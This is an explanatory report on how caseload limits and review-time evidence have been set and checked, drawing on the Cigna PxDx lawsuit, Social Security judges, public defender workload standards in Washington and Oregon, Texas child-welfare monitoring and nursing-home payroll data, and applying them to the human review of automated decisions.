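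Cigna's software, PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a bill with the diagnosis and flags mismatches for denial. The plaintiffs who sued in July 2023 say that doctors then denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). If so, the average is misleading, because it suggests that a doctor glanced at each claim for a second, when a doctor who signs a batch may not have looked at any individual claim. The dispute would then be about whether a mismatch between two codes is enough to settle a claim, or whether a doctor has to consider the patient, as the plaintiffs say California law requires.

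Cigna has publicly described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments and is used only after patients have received treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

Cigna's most effective argument so far has been about whether PxDx was used on the plaintiffs' claims, not about speed. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the company said that two plaintiffs, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Christina Thornhill, could not sue over PxDx because it had not been used to deny their claims. Cigna supported the argument with a sworn statement from Dr. Julie Kessel. Judge Dale Drozd accepted it in March 2025 for those two and for a third plaintiff, Amanda Bredlow, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.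 A company-wide average did not help plaintiffs who could not show that their own claims were part of it. Bock did not have this problem, because the log recorded the seconds spent on his file.

The same order dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for benefits under their insurance plans. The other three can still seek other remedies under federal benefits law and California's law on unfair competition. The order decided who could sue and on what grounds, but the court has not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review was real. In August 2026 the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

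### Judges who approved almost everyone

Judges can sign too fast as well. The US Social Security Administration employs administrative law judges to hear appeals from people it refused disability benefits. In the 2010 fiscal year, 1,398 judges closed between 1 and 3,620 cases each, compared with the agency's benchmark of 500 to 700, according to *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012) by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. The judges granted benefits in 67% of their decisions on average, but individual rates ran from 8.6% to 99.7%.

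A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year and closes 3,620 cases has 33 minutes for each, while one who closes 700 has almost three hours. Thirty-three minutes is short for a disputed medical history and a hearing, but it is physically possible, and the count includes dismissals, which may need little reading. An approval rate near 100% is also ambiguous, since judges can honestly disagree about the same evidence. It is more suspicious here than elsewhere, though, because the agency assigns cases in rotation, so a judge is unlikely to have received only strong claims while colleagues in the same office received the weak ones.

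High volume may push judges towards approval. In 2013 the judges' association sued over the benchmark, calling it an illegal quota amounting to more than two decisions a day. The association's president, Randall Frye, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that if the agency sets its targets too high, "the easy way out is to pay the case". He said an approval might take three pages and a denial takes more. A claimant who wins also has no reason to appeal, so a careless approval is less likely than a careless denial to reach another judge. The agency denied that the benchmark was a quota and called it a productivity goal. It had set the figure in 2007 using trend data and the views of some regional managers, according to *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

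The Seventh Circuit rejected the lawsuit in 2015. It treated the case as a dispute over working conditions, which federal employees must pursue through the civil service system, so it did not decide whether judges could do their work properly at that pace. The agency eventually limited the number of cases it assigns to each judge in a year. Such a limit prevents totals like 3,620 without anyone having to prove that a particular judge failed to read the files. The limit does not settle why judges' approval rates differ. Congress asked the inspector general to look at that question again, which led to *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025).

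### Whether speed was enough on its own

None of these courts based its decision on speed alone. *Nielson* and *Bock* came closest, but in both the judges also pointed to things the lawyer had never examined. McNulty did not doubt the inference from the four seconds, but he wrote that he might have given them less weight if Gulko had learned the contents of the card agreement and the sale contract some other way.

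Claims based on volume alone have done worse. In *Richardson v. Midland Funding* (2013), a Maryland case that Pressler cited in its defence, one lawyer was counsel of record in about 11,668 other collection cases. The judge dismissed the suit because the plaintiff had not alleged enough about what the lawyer did or how the firm reviewed its files. The CFPB's complaint against Hanna included a similar kind of number, but it survived because it also described who picked the debtors, who drafted the papers and how long the lawyers were supposed to take.

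The most persuasive evidence concerned the specific signature in dispute. Stephan admitted under oath that he did not know whether his affidavits were true. Pressler's own computer recorded how long Bock's file was open, and the firm conceded which documents nobody had read. An outsider who has only a staffing ratio lacks such evidence, but the ratio may still justify a demand for the logs and for testimony, which could be its main use in court.

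The debt collection plaintiffs also had a legal advantage that people affected by automated decisions may lack. The statute they sued under treats a misleading signature as a violation in itself, so they did not have to prove that a proper review would have changed the result. Without such a rule, a company can admit that its reviewers were quick but argue that the outcome was right.

The review times in these cases were also extremely short. Four seconds is too little by any standard for a lawyer's review, so McNulty did not have to decide whether two minutes would have been enough, and he left the details to later cases. The Second Circuit had already declined to set a minimum time in an earlier appeal in the *Miller* dispute.

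## How a caseload limit is set: public defenders

The courts that ruled on hasty signatures never set a minimum time, but a regulator that wants a caseload cap has to pick a figure and defend it. The best-documented attempt to do this is for American public defenders, the lawyers governments pay to represent people accused of crimes who can't afford a lawyer. Public defenders and their funders have argued for more than fifty years about how many clients one lawyer can take.

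### The limits of 1973

In 1973 the federal National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals recommended that a public defender handle no more than 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year. Felonies are more serious crimes, usually punishable by more than a year in prison. At these limits, a lawyer working 2,080 hours a year (52 weeks of 40 hours) would have about 13.9 hours for each felony or 5.2 for each misdemeanour.

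The commission took its figures largely from a committee of the National Legal Aid and Defender Association, and they were not based on any study of how long the work takes. The felony limit also counts a murder case and a car theft case equally, although the murder case may take many times as much work.

States and counties adopted the numbers anyway. Until the end of 2025, Washington State's limits were 150 felonies or, in places that did not weight cases by difficulty, 400 misdemeanours, according to the old text in the Washington Supreme Court's *Adoption of Amendments to the Standards for Indigent Defense* (2025). The work has changed a good deal since 1973. Two Oregon defender organisations that sued over their caseloads in 2025 pointed out that lawyers now have to watch police body-camera footage, and called the standards behind their quotas "antiquated and thoroughly discredited"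 (Bartholomew, *2 public defense nonprofits allowed to limit caseloads, Oregon judge rules*, 2026).

### From expert estimates to 36 cases

In 2023 Nicholas Pace, Malia Brink, Cynthia Lee and Stephen Hanlon published a replacement, the *National Public Defense Workload Study*. It was a joint project of the research organisation RAND, the American Bar Association, the National Center for State Courts and Hanlon's law office. The researchers first reviewed 17 state workload studies published between 2005 and 2022. They sorted adult criminal cases into 11 types, mostly by the seriousness of the charge, and recruited a panel of 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers from around the country to estimate how many hours a lawyer needs, on average, to represent a client in each type of case reasonably effectively under prevailing professional norms.

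The panel used the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to draw one forecast from many experts. Each expert gives an estimate anonymously. The organisers then show everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the experts may revise their figures in another round. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback can help experts notice that they have misunderstood a question. The panel arrived at the following averages. The last column divides 2,080 hours by each average and rounds down.

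| Type of case | Hours per case | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Felony that can bring life without parole | 286 | 7 |
| Murder | 248 | 8 |
| Serious sex felony | 167 | 12 |
| Other serious felony | 99 | 21 |
| Mid-level felony | 57 | 36 |
| Low-level felony | 35 | 59 |
| Serious drink- or drug-driving case | 33 | 63 |
| Serious misdemeanour | 22.3 | 93 |
| Minor drink- or drug-driving case | 19 | 109 |
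| Minor misdemeanour | 13.8 | 150 |
| Probation or parole violation | 13.5 | 154 |

A lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year and spends 57 hours on each mid-level felony can handle about 36 a year if they take no other cases. The 1973 limit would have allowed 150, leaving less than a quarter as much time for each.

Few lawyers handle only one type of case, so in practice the limit applies to their total hours. The number of cases of each type times the hours each one needs, added up across all types, must not exceed the hours in the lawyer's year. Ten mid-level felonies and twenty low-level ones take 1,270 hours, which leaves room for 58 minor misdemeanours. The hours can also be converted into case weights. If a low-level felony counts as one case, a mid-level felony counts as 57 ÷ 35, or about 1.6, and a murder as about 7.

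### Three ways to dispute the number

The panel estimated how much time lawyers should spend on a case. Dividing the hours they actually log by their number of cases would reproduce the caseload in dispute, because a lawyer who carries 150 felonies and works 2,080 hours a year can't average more than 13.9 hours a case. The Social Security Administration's target for its judges has the same weakness, since the agency based it partly on trend data. But people who are asked what a case needs, and who don't have to pay for it, may describe better work than the law requires. The study also did not test whether clients do better when their lawyers spend 57 hours instead of 40.

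The panel consisted entirely of defence lawyers, whose profession gains from lower caseloads. Anonymity stops them from deferring to one another, but it can't remove an interest they all share. The usual argument for such a panel is that nobody else knows the work well enough to estimate it. That is probably true of the details, but judges and prosecutors also see a lot of the work and might have caught an inflated figure.

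The study is much better evidence that the 1973 limits were too high than it is for any exact replacement. Even if every one of the panel's estimates was twice too high, a lawyer could take only 72 mid-level felonies, 118 low-level felonies or 301 minor misdemeanours a year, which is still below the 1973 limits. The old limit of 150 would be right for low-level felonies only if the panel had overestimated by a factor of about 2.5.

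The result also depends on the length of the working year. A lawyer who spends 2,080 hours a year on cases takes no holidays or sick leave and does no training or administration. Washington's new limits of 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits a year appear to be based on about 1,650 hours of casework. At the study's 35 hours for a low-level felony, 47 cases take 1,645 hours, and at 13.8 hours for a minor misdemeanour, 120 cases take 1,656. Using 1,650 hours instead of 2,080 lowers the cap for mid-level felonies from 36 to 28, with no change in the panel's estimate of the work per case.

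Even a perfect estimate would be of limited use for showing that somebody did not do the work. The panel's 57 hours are the average needed for competent representation, not a threshold below which review must be nominal. A lawyer with 60 mid-level felonies exceeds the study's caseload figure by two thirds but still has almost 35 hours for each client. That may be too little for some clients, but it doesn't show that the lawyer never opened the files. A regulator who sets a cap by asking experts what good review requires will get a sensible staffing plan but rather weak evidence against firms that exceed the cap.

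### Washington's new limits

The Washington Supreme Court unanimously adopted the new caseload limits in June 2025, HeraldNet reported, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. They cut the limit for felonies by 69%.

The limits are in credits because the court encourages local governments to weight cases by the work they need, and allows them to use the RAND study's method. A government that adopts weights must publish them in a written policy, file them with the state's Office of Public Defense and update them periodically. Lawyers may not make up their own weights. Where no such policy exists, each felony counts as one credit, so the formal limit is 47 felonies, whether they are murders or thefts. The standards say that a lawyer with a harder mix of cases should have a lower limit, but they don't specify how much lower.

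Some of the counting rules address problems that a cap on reviewers would also face. A guilty plea at the first court appearance counts as a full case, although it may take only minutes. The court presumes that such pleas are rare and need careful evaluation, so an office can't make room for more clients by pleading them out quickly. Experience does not raise anyone's limit, even for experts who work unusually fast. But lawyers with less than six months of full-time criminal defence work should get no more than two thirds of the maximum. The limits also assume full support and a fairly even flow of cases over the year.

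Reaching the numbers may take until 2036. The Washington State Bar Association had proposed a phase-in of three years, according to WSBA's *Defense Standards*, but the court allowed ten. Local governments that can't comply at once must lower their caseloads each year by at least a tenth of the original gap. The Washington Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Standards for Indigent Defense* (2025) works this out as follows:

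- felonies: (150 − 47) × 10% = 10.3 credits a year
- misdemeanours: (300 − 120) × 10% = 18 credits a year

The misdemeanour calculation starts from 300, the old limit for places that weighted their cases. No place may use the schedule to raise caseloads, even if it is ahead of it. A county that makes only the required reductions will have a felony limit of 98.5 after five of them, still more than twice the standard. Its lawyers will be within the law, but a court that treated their compliance as proof that they had adequate time would be relying on a number the state has already rejected. A phased limit on reviewers would create the same problem, because for years a firm's compliance would mostly show that it had kept to the timetable.

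The long schedule is a concession to cost. Cascade PBS (2025) reported that officials and advocates expected the cost of felony defence to triple, which is close to the ratio of the old limit to the new one (150 ÷ 47 ≈ 3.2). Washington's counties pay for most of their justice system from local revenue. In *Unfunded Mandate Threatens to Decimate Public Safety and Local Budgets*, their association, WSAC, called the order an impossible burden without more state money. The counties also doubt that there are enough lawyers to hire. These objections do not address how long a felony takes, but they explain why counties may be unable to afford a limit that experts can defend. The court has ordered an evaluation after three years.

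### The lawyer's own certificate

Washington relies heavily on lawyers to report their own compliance. An appointed lawyer must file a signed certificate in every criminal, juvenile offender and civil commitment case, and another every quarter with each court or appointing authority. The lawyer certifies that they are keeping within the caseload limits, adjusted for the phase-in and for the share of their working time that goes to public defence. They also state what percentage of that time they spend in each court, but the form has no space for the number of cases or the hours worked on them.

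The certificate is also a sign-off, and a busy lawyer could sign it as routinely as Stephan signed affidavits. Lawyers risk their licences if they lie to a court, which makes their word more credible than a firm's assurance about its own staff. The standards also recommend a case-management system that records assignments, hours and outcomes, with regular checks by administrators. Without an independent check like this, a signed certificate doesn't prove that what it certifies is true.

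In March 2026 the court decided what legal force the limits have. The dispute concerned people whom hospitals wanted to commit for psychiatric treatment against their will. These people have a right to a lawyer, and each lawyer's limit for this work is 250 cases a year, or 20.8 a month. King County's public defence department had 14 staff lawyers and two supervisors for these cases, and contracts with private lawyers covered another 55 cases a month. Under the limit, the 14 lawyers and the contractors could take about 347 cases a month, but the department was receiving about 408, or 4,900 a year. From April 2024 it ran out of capacity before the end of each month and told the trial court that it would assign no more lawyers without an order. The county had the money to hire more lawyers but couldn't find them.

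Justice Yu (2026), in *In re Det. of M.E. & R.S*, held that the limits are mandatory and that judges may not order lawyers to exceed them. The hospital had argued that they were only guidelines, because the text said that a caseload "should not exceed" the maximum. Yu cited the certification requirement as a reason to treat the limits as binding, since lawyers could not honestly certify their compliance if judges could make them exceed the limits.

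The department nevertheless lost on the issue that mattered most to it. The trial judge had ordered it to provide a lawyer but let it decide who that lawyer would be and "what caseloads they maintain". Yu held that this was not an order to break the limits. The opinion doesn't explain how a department with no spare lawyers could obey both the order and the limit, and Yu declined to discuss remedies because the cases had ended.

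The hospital also disputed the department's method of counting and noted that prosecutors handled the same cases with fewer lawyers. Yu accepted the trial court's finding that the lawyers had full caseloads, which was based on undisputed declarations from the department. Judges in Washington may not manage or oversee public defence services, so they have good reason not to audit a defender's caseload. That reason would not apply to a company defending its own sign-offs in court.

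Yu took a middle position, shared by both sides, on whether a breach of the limit is evidence of poor representation. A lawyer who exceeds the limit has not automatically failed the client, but the excess "may provide evidence of ineffective assistance in individual cases". The same court had reasoned this way in *State v. A.N.J.* (2010), when it let a boy withdraw a guilty plea he had entered at age 12. His lawyer had a very large caseload, had spent only an hour or so with him before the plea and had not investigated the accusation. The caseload helped explain these failures, but could not have proved ineffective assistance without them.

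The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, has sued over similar failures in California. In 2020 it settled a case against the state and Fresno County that was based partly on excessive caseloads, according to the ACLU of Southern California. In another case, against Kern County, it alleges that tens of thousands of people pleaded guilty without ever speaking to a lawyer. If true, this would show that their representation was nominal, even without caseload figures.

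### What happens when the lawyers run out

In January 2022, before the national study appeared, the American Bar Association and the accounting firm Moss Adams used a Delphi panel to estimate that Oregon's public defence cases required 1,888 full-time lawyers. The state had the equivalent of 592, or 31% of that number.

A state with too few public defenders can overload them so that every defendant nominally has a lawyer, or it can respect a caseload limit and leave some defendants without one. Oregon did a good deal of both. Merison (2026), in *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*, reports that more than 4,000 defendants had no lawyer by April 2025.

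Courts then began to limit the wait for a lawyer. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order to release jailed defendants, except those charged with murder, if they had gone seven days without a lawyer (ABA Journal, *Citing 'Sixth Amendment nightmare,' 9th Circuit allows pretrial release of defendants*). Those released still faced prosecution.

On February 5, 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court went further in *State v. Roberts*. It ruled that a court must ordinarily dismiss the charges once an eligible defendant has gone without a lawyer for more than 60 consecutive days in a misdemeanour case, or 90 in a felony case. The court's *Media Release* (2026) explains that without a lawyer, a defendant can't challenge restrictions such as bail conditions or move the case forward, and may feel pressure to give up the right to a lawyer altogether. The prosecution may refile the charges when a lawyer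 is available. Roberts himself had waited almost a year after his first appearance before the trial court dismissed his case.

Wilson and Dake (2026) reported in *Criminal charges must be dismissed if defendant can’t get a lawyer* that more than 1,400 cases were open to dismissal, over 900 of them in Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland. Two district attorneys wrote, "Our house is on fire," in a statement quoted by Jefferson Public Radio (2026).

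Two weeks later, a trial judge, Michael Wetzel, ruled in the lawsuit that two defender organisations had brought against the Oregon Public Defense Commission, the state agency that hires them. The organisations said the commission had turned an intended maximum caseload into a minimum for every lawyer. The commission's new contract penalised organisations that refused cases beyond what they believed they could ethically handle. Wetzel, who had already found that clause unconstitutional, now held that the two organisations did not have to take cases beyond their capacity. Bartholomew expected the state to appeal.

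Whoever pays per lawyer will be tempted to treat a caseload cap as a quota, because a lawyer who takes fewer cases seems to be doing less work than the state paid for. The commission's director, Ken Sanchagrin, testified that legislators were pressing it hard to spend money efficiently. Similarly, a firm with a legal maximum of 90 reviews a day could easily come to expect 90 from every reviewer, including those assigned difficult files.

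Before the two February rulings, the shortage deprived defendants of an effective defence. If lawyers may now refuse excess cases and courts must dismiss those that wait too long, the state loses prosecutions instead. This gives the state a stronger reason to hire, but it also means that some people who may be guilty go free, at least for a time, and that some victims see their cases collapse.

In September 2026 Governor Tina Kotek announced that the number of defendants waiting for a lawyer had dropped 66% in a year, as Merison reported. New lawyers or better management could explain the drop, but the number also falls when courts dismiss cases or when the same lawyers take on more clients. OPB's *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says* (2026) reports that an audit by Oregon's Secretary of State found in December that the commission can't tell whether the lawyers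 it hires do the work they bill for, or how well they do it. The commission also lacks the data to evaluate their workloads, Dake (2026) added. The state therefore can't tell whether defendants who are assigned a lawyer are actually being represented.

### From defenders to reviewers

The method carries over fairly well to the review of automated decisions. A benefits office could sort its cases into types, ask experienced caseworkers how long a proper review of each type takes, and divide the time reviewers actually have by that figure. Suppose the caseworkers settled on six minutes for a routine income mismatch and 30 minutes for a disputed refusal, and that a seven-hour day leaves 330 minutes for reviewing. The cap would be 55 routine cases or 11 disputed ones a day, and each disputed case would count as five routine ones. The office should publish both the review times and the working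 day it assumed, so that outsiders can challenge them separately.

The hours set for public defenders can't be applied directly to reviewers. A defender has to build a case, and the 57 hours for a mid-level felony include work such as interviewing the client, finding witnesses, negotiating with the prosecutor and appearing in court. A reviewer starts with an existing file and recommendation and has to decide whether the recommendation is right, which usually takes much less time. A firm therefore can't excuse a high caseload by pointing out that its reviewers spend well under the 13.9 hours per case that the 1973 limits gave to a felony. But if the machine's data lacks the fact that would change the result, the reviewer has to find it, and the job begins to resemble a defender's.

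The RAND researchers had to rely on judgment because nobody knows what the right outcome of a criminal defence would have been. Reviews of machine decisions are easier to measure, because an office can give its reviewers cases with known errors and see how many they catch at different speeds. It could then set review times partly from the results and rely less on a panel whose members have an interest in the answer. Reviewers might want lighter caseloads, while experts chosen by the firm might prefer a limit it already meets.

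Public defenders also have protections that a reviewer at an insurer or a benefits office usually lacks. Their professional rules require them to be competent and diligent, and courts in Washington and Oregon have now backed lawyers who refuse more cases than they can handle. A reviewer who refused to take more than 55 files in a day would have to rely on the manager's goodwill. A defendant also generally notices if the lawyer never calls and can complain to a judge, while someone refused a benefit by a machine rarely knows that there was a reviewer.

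Oregon can't stop having criminal defendants when its public defenders have full caseloads, although *Roberts* now forces it to let some defendants go. A firm has more control over how many decisions it automates, so a shortage of reviewers is a much weaker excuse for nominal sign-off than a shortage of lawyers was for Oregon.

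## How caseloads are counted and checked: child welfare and nursing homes

A reviewer ratio is useful as evidence only if someone outside the firm can check it. Washington mostly relies on public defenders' own reports of their caseloads. American child welfare agencies and nursing homes have faced closer checks. Court-appointed monitors have tested child welfare agencies' caseload figures, partly by interviewing caseworkers. The federal government collects nursing homes' payroll records, which reveal less than interviews about what the work involves but can cover a whole country every day of the year.

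### Children, families and "stages"

A caseworker for children in state care visits them, arranges services such as medical treatment and watches for signs of abuse. The Child Welfare League of America, which publishes professional standards, recommends at most 12 to 15 children per worker, according to the Fifth Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Texas later adopted a range of 14 to 17 children. In 2015, Indiana's statutory limits were 12 or 17, depending on the job.

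These numbers do not all count the same thing. Indiana's limit of 12 applies to active cases at initial assessment, when staff investigate a report of abuse or neglect, while its limit of 17 applies to children already receiving services. A family with four children might count as one case under the first limit and would count as four under the second. The New Jersey Child Welfare Panel's *Period II Monitoring Report* (2005) sorted some staff by how many families they had. A caseworker with eight families of three children each has a caseload of 8 by that method and 24 by the Texas one.

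Caseloads can reasonably be counted by child or by family. Three siblings in one foster home may need only one visit, but they need three if they live in three towns. For an outsider to check a caseload, the unit must stay the same and the limit must have been written for that unit. A firm that reviews automated decisions also has to choose a unit, because a sign-off can cover a claim, a customer or a batch.

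Texas counted child welfare caseloads in a unit that was hard to interpret. In 2011, a group of children in the state's long-term custody sued over the dangers of its foster care system. When the case went to trial in 2014, the state had no caseload limit, and its Department of Family and Protective Services counted "stages", each of which was one aspect of the work for a child or family. In *M.D. v. Abbott* (2024), Judge Janis Graham Jack of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recalled that experts for both sides "could barely understand" the method. The resulting counts were hard to compare with a professional standard. The court later ordered the department to count children.

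### Who counts as a caseworker

The department's count of staff was no better. It included people on maternity or medical leave, as well as secondary workers, who helped with a case but had much less responsibility than the primary caseworker. It also included "fictive workers" that the department had created out of overtime. If ten caseworkers each work four extra hours a week, their overtime adds up to one more full-time job. With 200 children, counting eleven workers gives an average caseload of about 18, although each of the ten real workers is responsible for 20. Counting overtime would make sense when calculating hours per child, but not when counting people.

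Vacant posts have a similar effect. If an agency responsible for 1,600 children has a budget for 100 caseworkers but 20 of the posts are empty, it has 16 children per post and 20 per worker. The difference matters most in agencies that lose staff quickly. In Texas, about 36% of caseworkers were leaving each year by the time of a hearing in December 2023.

Texas later adopted rules that deal with some of these problems. New caseworkers get no cases during their first 12 to 13 weeks of training. They may then have up to 6 children in the first month, up to 12 in the second, and a full caseload from the third. The court also required the department to adjust caseloads for part-time staff and for staff who also do other work.

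Supervisors needed a formula, because some of them also look after children themselves. The court's monitors treated seven caseworkers as a full load for a supervisor and 17 children as a full load for a caseworker, so that

workload = (caseworkers supervised ÷ 7) + (children ÷ 17).

A supervisor with six caseworkers and a personal caseload of four children has a workload of about 109%. In June 2022, 20 of the 25 supervisors with personal caseloads were above 100% by this measure. The monitors did not find a satisfactory weight for secondary assignments and left them out of the calculation.

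The two sides agreed on the range of 14 to 17 in December 2019, and Jack approved it. It replaced a study of the work that Jack had ordered. The Fifth Circuit had upheld that part of the order earlier that year, as Justia's *M.D. v. Abbott* (2019) summarises. The agreement saved time and gave everyone a clear number, but it is weaker evidence of what a caseworker can safely handle than even the public defenders' panel of experts.

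### How court monitors check the numbers

A court supervised the reform of New Jersey's child welfare system for about two decades. The monitor, the Center for the Study of Social Policy (CSSP), was responsible for "independently assessing" the state's compliance with the court's orders, according to Meltzer (2022), who led the work. NBC Philadelphia's *Concerns Linger for NJ Child Welfare Agency* reports that CSSP's assessment for the first half of 2011 drew on interviews as well as data and found that the state had met 24 of 55 performance measures. CSSP's *Addendum Report of New Jersey DCF for the Transition Period* (2023) records that a federal judge ended the case in April 2023. By then the state had put caseload limits into law and provided for independent review to continue after the court's supervision ended.

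In Texas, court monitors tested the state's caseload figures by interviewing caseworkers. The court had instructed the monitors to "independently verify" the state's data and let them review case records and conduct audits, according to *Sixth Report of the Monitors* (Fowler and Ryan, 2023). Each month the department sent them a list showing how many children each caseworker had on the last day of the month. Between February and July 2022, the monitoring team chose 178 caseworkers from 65 counties and interviewed them by video. The interviewer and caseworker went through the caseworker's list of children name by name and discussed any other duties. The team then compared the answers with the department's figures.

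The figures were mostly right. The number of children matched exactly for 93% of the caseworkers the team could compare, and was within one for 98%. The monitors could therefore rely on the department's report that 85% of caseworkers had 17 children or fewer in June 2022, up from 74% in January. Only 6% had 21 or more. According to the Fifth Circuit, nearly half had that many in June 2014.

Comparing the lists also exposed errors that no caseworker would have noticed. When a private contractor took over casework in one region in March 2022, the department's system still listed many of the contractor's staff as state employees. The monitors discarded that month's figures for the contractor. From April to June, an average of only 49% of the contractor's caseworkers were within the limit, compared with 80% of all caseworkers over the half-year. An agency can make its own caseloads look better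 by moving work to a contractor, unless someone counts the contractor's staff too.

### The work that the count left out

The interviews also revealed a large amount of work missing from the caseload figures. Texas often had no foster home or licensed facility for a child, so it housed some children in offices, hotels and rented houses and required caseworkers to supervise them there. Of the 178 caseworkers, 106 said they had worked such shifts in the first half of 2022. Among the department's own staff, 80% said they had. These children did not count toward a caseworker's caseload unless they were already on that caseworker's list.

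Hannah Reveile, a former caseworker, testified that she had the highest caseload in her office, with 16 children, eight of whom had special needs. She was within the limit, but she had to work as many extra shifts as everyone else, and by the end she was working five or six a month. She had started these shifts within a month of joining the department, well before she was eligible for cases of her own.

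At the December 2023 hearing, Jack told Erica Bañuelos, the official responsible for monitoring caseloads, that the department had to count this work. Bañuelos replied that she would follow the court's order, which she understood to cover only the children on a worker's primary caseload. Asked whether she understood the judge's point, she said she could not answer yes or no, according to Courthouse News' *Judge considers sanctioning Texas again in foster care reform case*.

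The order measures caseload by the number of children, so an overnight shift does not add to it. But the order also requires a lower caseload for staff who spend part of their time "in other functions", and supervising somebody else's children overnight is probably such a function. The department could answer that the shifts were overtime and took no time away from the caseworkers' full-time jobs. That answer is hard to accept when a caseworker finishes a night shift and starts the day job a few hours later, and one expert witness described such workers as having "a job and a half".

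Jack tried to calculate how much the official figures understated the work:

- Caseworkers spent about 725,124 hours on these shifts in 2023.
- A full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, so the shifts amounted to about 363 full-time jobs.
- The department had about 1,200 caseworkers, who were therefore doing the work of 1,563.
- Their caseloads were too low by about 30%.

By this calculation, a caseworker with 17 children and shifts has as much work as one with 22 children and no shifts. But the 30% is probably too high. The hours for 2023 appear to be a reasonable projection from the first ten months. Spread over 1,200 people, they come to about 50 hours a month each, which is the top of the range a witness gave at the hearing (five to ten shifts of five hours). In the 2022 interviews, when the yearly total was only slightly lower, fewer than a third of the department's caseworkers with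 shifts reported more than 35 hours a month. Probably either other staff covered some of the shifts or the count of 1,200 left out some of the caseworkers who worked them. At 25 hours a month, the undercount would be 15%, and a caseload of 17 would be equivalent to nearly 20, which is still above the limit.

The dispute shows that caseload records alone can mislead someone trying to verify a reviewer ratio. The department's count was accurate by its own definition, and an auditor who compared only those records would have approved it. The monitors learned of the extra work by asking people what else they did during the day.

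### How the appeals court limited the sanctions

Jack's 427-page order of April 2024 criticised the department's caseload figures at length, but its sanctions were for slow and inadequate investigations of alleged abuse. She held the head of another state agency in contempt and imposed fines of $100,000 a day.

In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the fines and removed Jack from the case. In *M. D. v. Abbott*, Judge Jones (2024) wrote that the fines were partly a punishment for past failures, which the state could no longer correct, so the state should have had the protections of a criminal trial, including a jury. Federal courts also may not punish a state financially for past conduct in this kind of lawsuit. Jones cited Jack's "highly antagonistic demeanor" towards the state's side as one reason for removing her.

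The court also held that the state had substantially complied with the orders on investigations, a result that depended on which investigations were counted. The monitors had examined 69 investigations by one unit in detail and disagreed with the outcome of 38, or 55%. Jones compared those failures with the thousands of investigations that the two agencies conduct. In an earlier sample of 954 from the whole system, the monitors had agreed with 95% of the outcomes. The original orders covered the whole system, so the choice had a legal basis, but the children whose cases went to the worst unit did not benefit from good work elsewhere. A large company could similarly defend a small team of hasty reviewers by comparing their errors with the total number of decisions it reviews.

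When the Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, a dissenting judge wrote that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions of that court and the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025. Because the contempt finding did not concern caseloads, the appeal did not settle whether overtime shifts should count toward them.

The monitors remain in place under a new judge. In reports released in June 2026, they found that more than 82% of the caseloads they examined for 2023 and 2024 were within the agreed range, and called the department's performance "strong", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Three private contractors did worse. During that period, Jack found that the overtime shifts made the limit meaningless, so the 82% may be a correct count of children but a poor guide to how much time each child got.

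This kind of verification is also expensive. The state told the appeals court that it had spent $60 million on the monitors, on top of $150 million on complying with the orders. That money paid for much more than checking caseloads, and a company whose software already records every assignment would be far cheaper to inspect. But sending an inspector to interview staff will always cost more than having the company fill in a form.

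### Indiana's cap and the caseworker who sued

In Indiana there was little dispute about the count. The law required the state's Department of Child Services to employ enough caseworkers in each region to keep caseloads within 12 assessments or 17 children. The department also had to report its caseloads every year and, if they were too high, submit a written plan to reduce them. In 2017 only one of its 19 regions met the limits, according to WFYI's *State Supreme Court Won't Force DCS To Comply With Caseload Limits* (2017).

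Mary Price, a caseworker who said she had 43 children, asked the courts to order the department to comply with the caseload law. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously refused. In *Price v. Indiana Department of Child Services*, Justice Slaughter (2017) explained that such an order can compel only a specific act that leaves the official no discretion, such as paying a salary or ruling on a permit application. The caseload law required an outcome, which the department could reach by hiring, moving staff or other means, and a court supervising those choices would become entangled in running the agency. Slaughter also agreed with the lower court that the law was meant to benefit the public, so it gave individual caseworkers no right to sue. Price could still file a complaint through the civil service system.

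The limits were still mandatory after the ruling, since the legislature could act on the annual reports, but the people who knew most about the breach had no way to enforce the law in court. Washington's limits on public defenders were easier to enforce, partly because judges only had to refrain from ordering lawyers to exceed them. A law on automated decisions could avoid Indiana's difficulty by attaching the limit to a specific act. For example, it could forbid a company to send a refusal if the reviewer who approved it had already reached the day's maximum.

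### Payroll records in nursing homes

In nursing homes, the ratio is hours of nursing care per resident per day. For years, the public figures came from forms that the homes filled in themselves at their annual inspection. The forms covered about two weeks, a period when the homes had good reason to be well staffed.

In 2016 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much nursing home care, began collecting payroll-based staffing data, as the Affordable Care Act required. CMS has used the data in its public five-star ratings of nursing homes since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC 2019). Payroll records are harder to inflate than figures entered on a form, because an employer that invents an hour of work also has to explain why nobody was paid for it. They also show staffing for each day, not just an average.

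The daily figures were much worse than the ratings had suggested. *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018, along with the homes' own staffing reports, resident numbers and inspection dates (HealthDay, 2019). More than half of the homes met the staffing level CMS expected on fewer than 20% of days (Lagasse, *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*).

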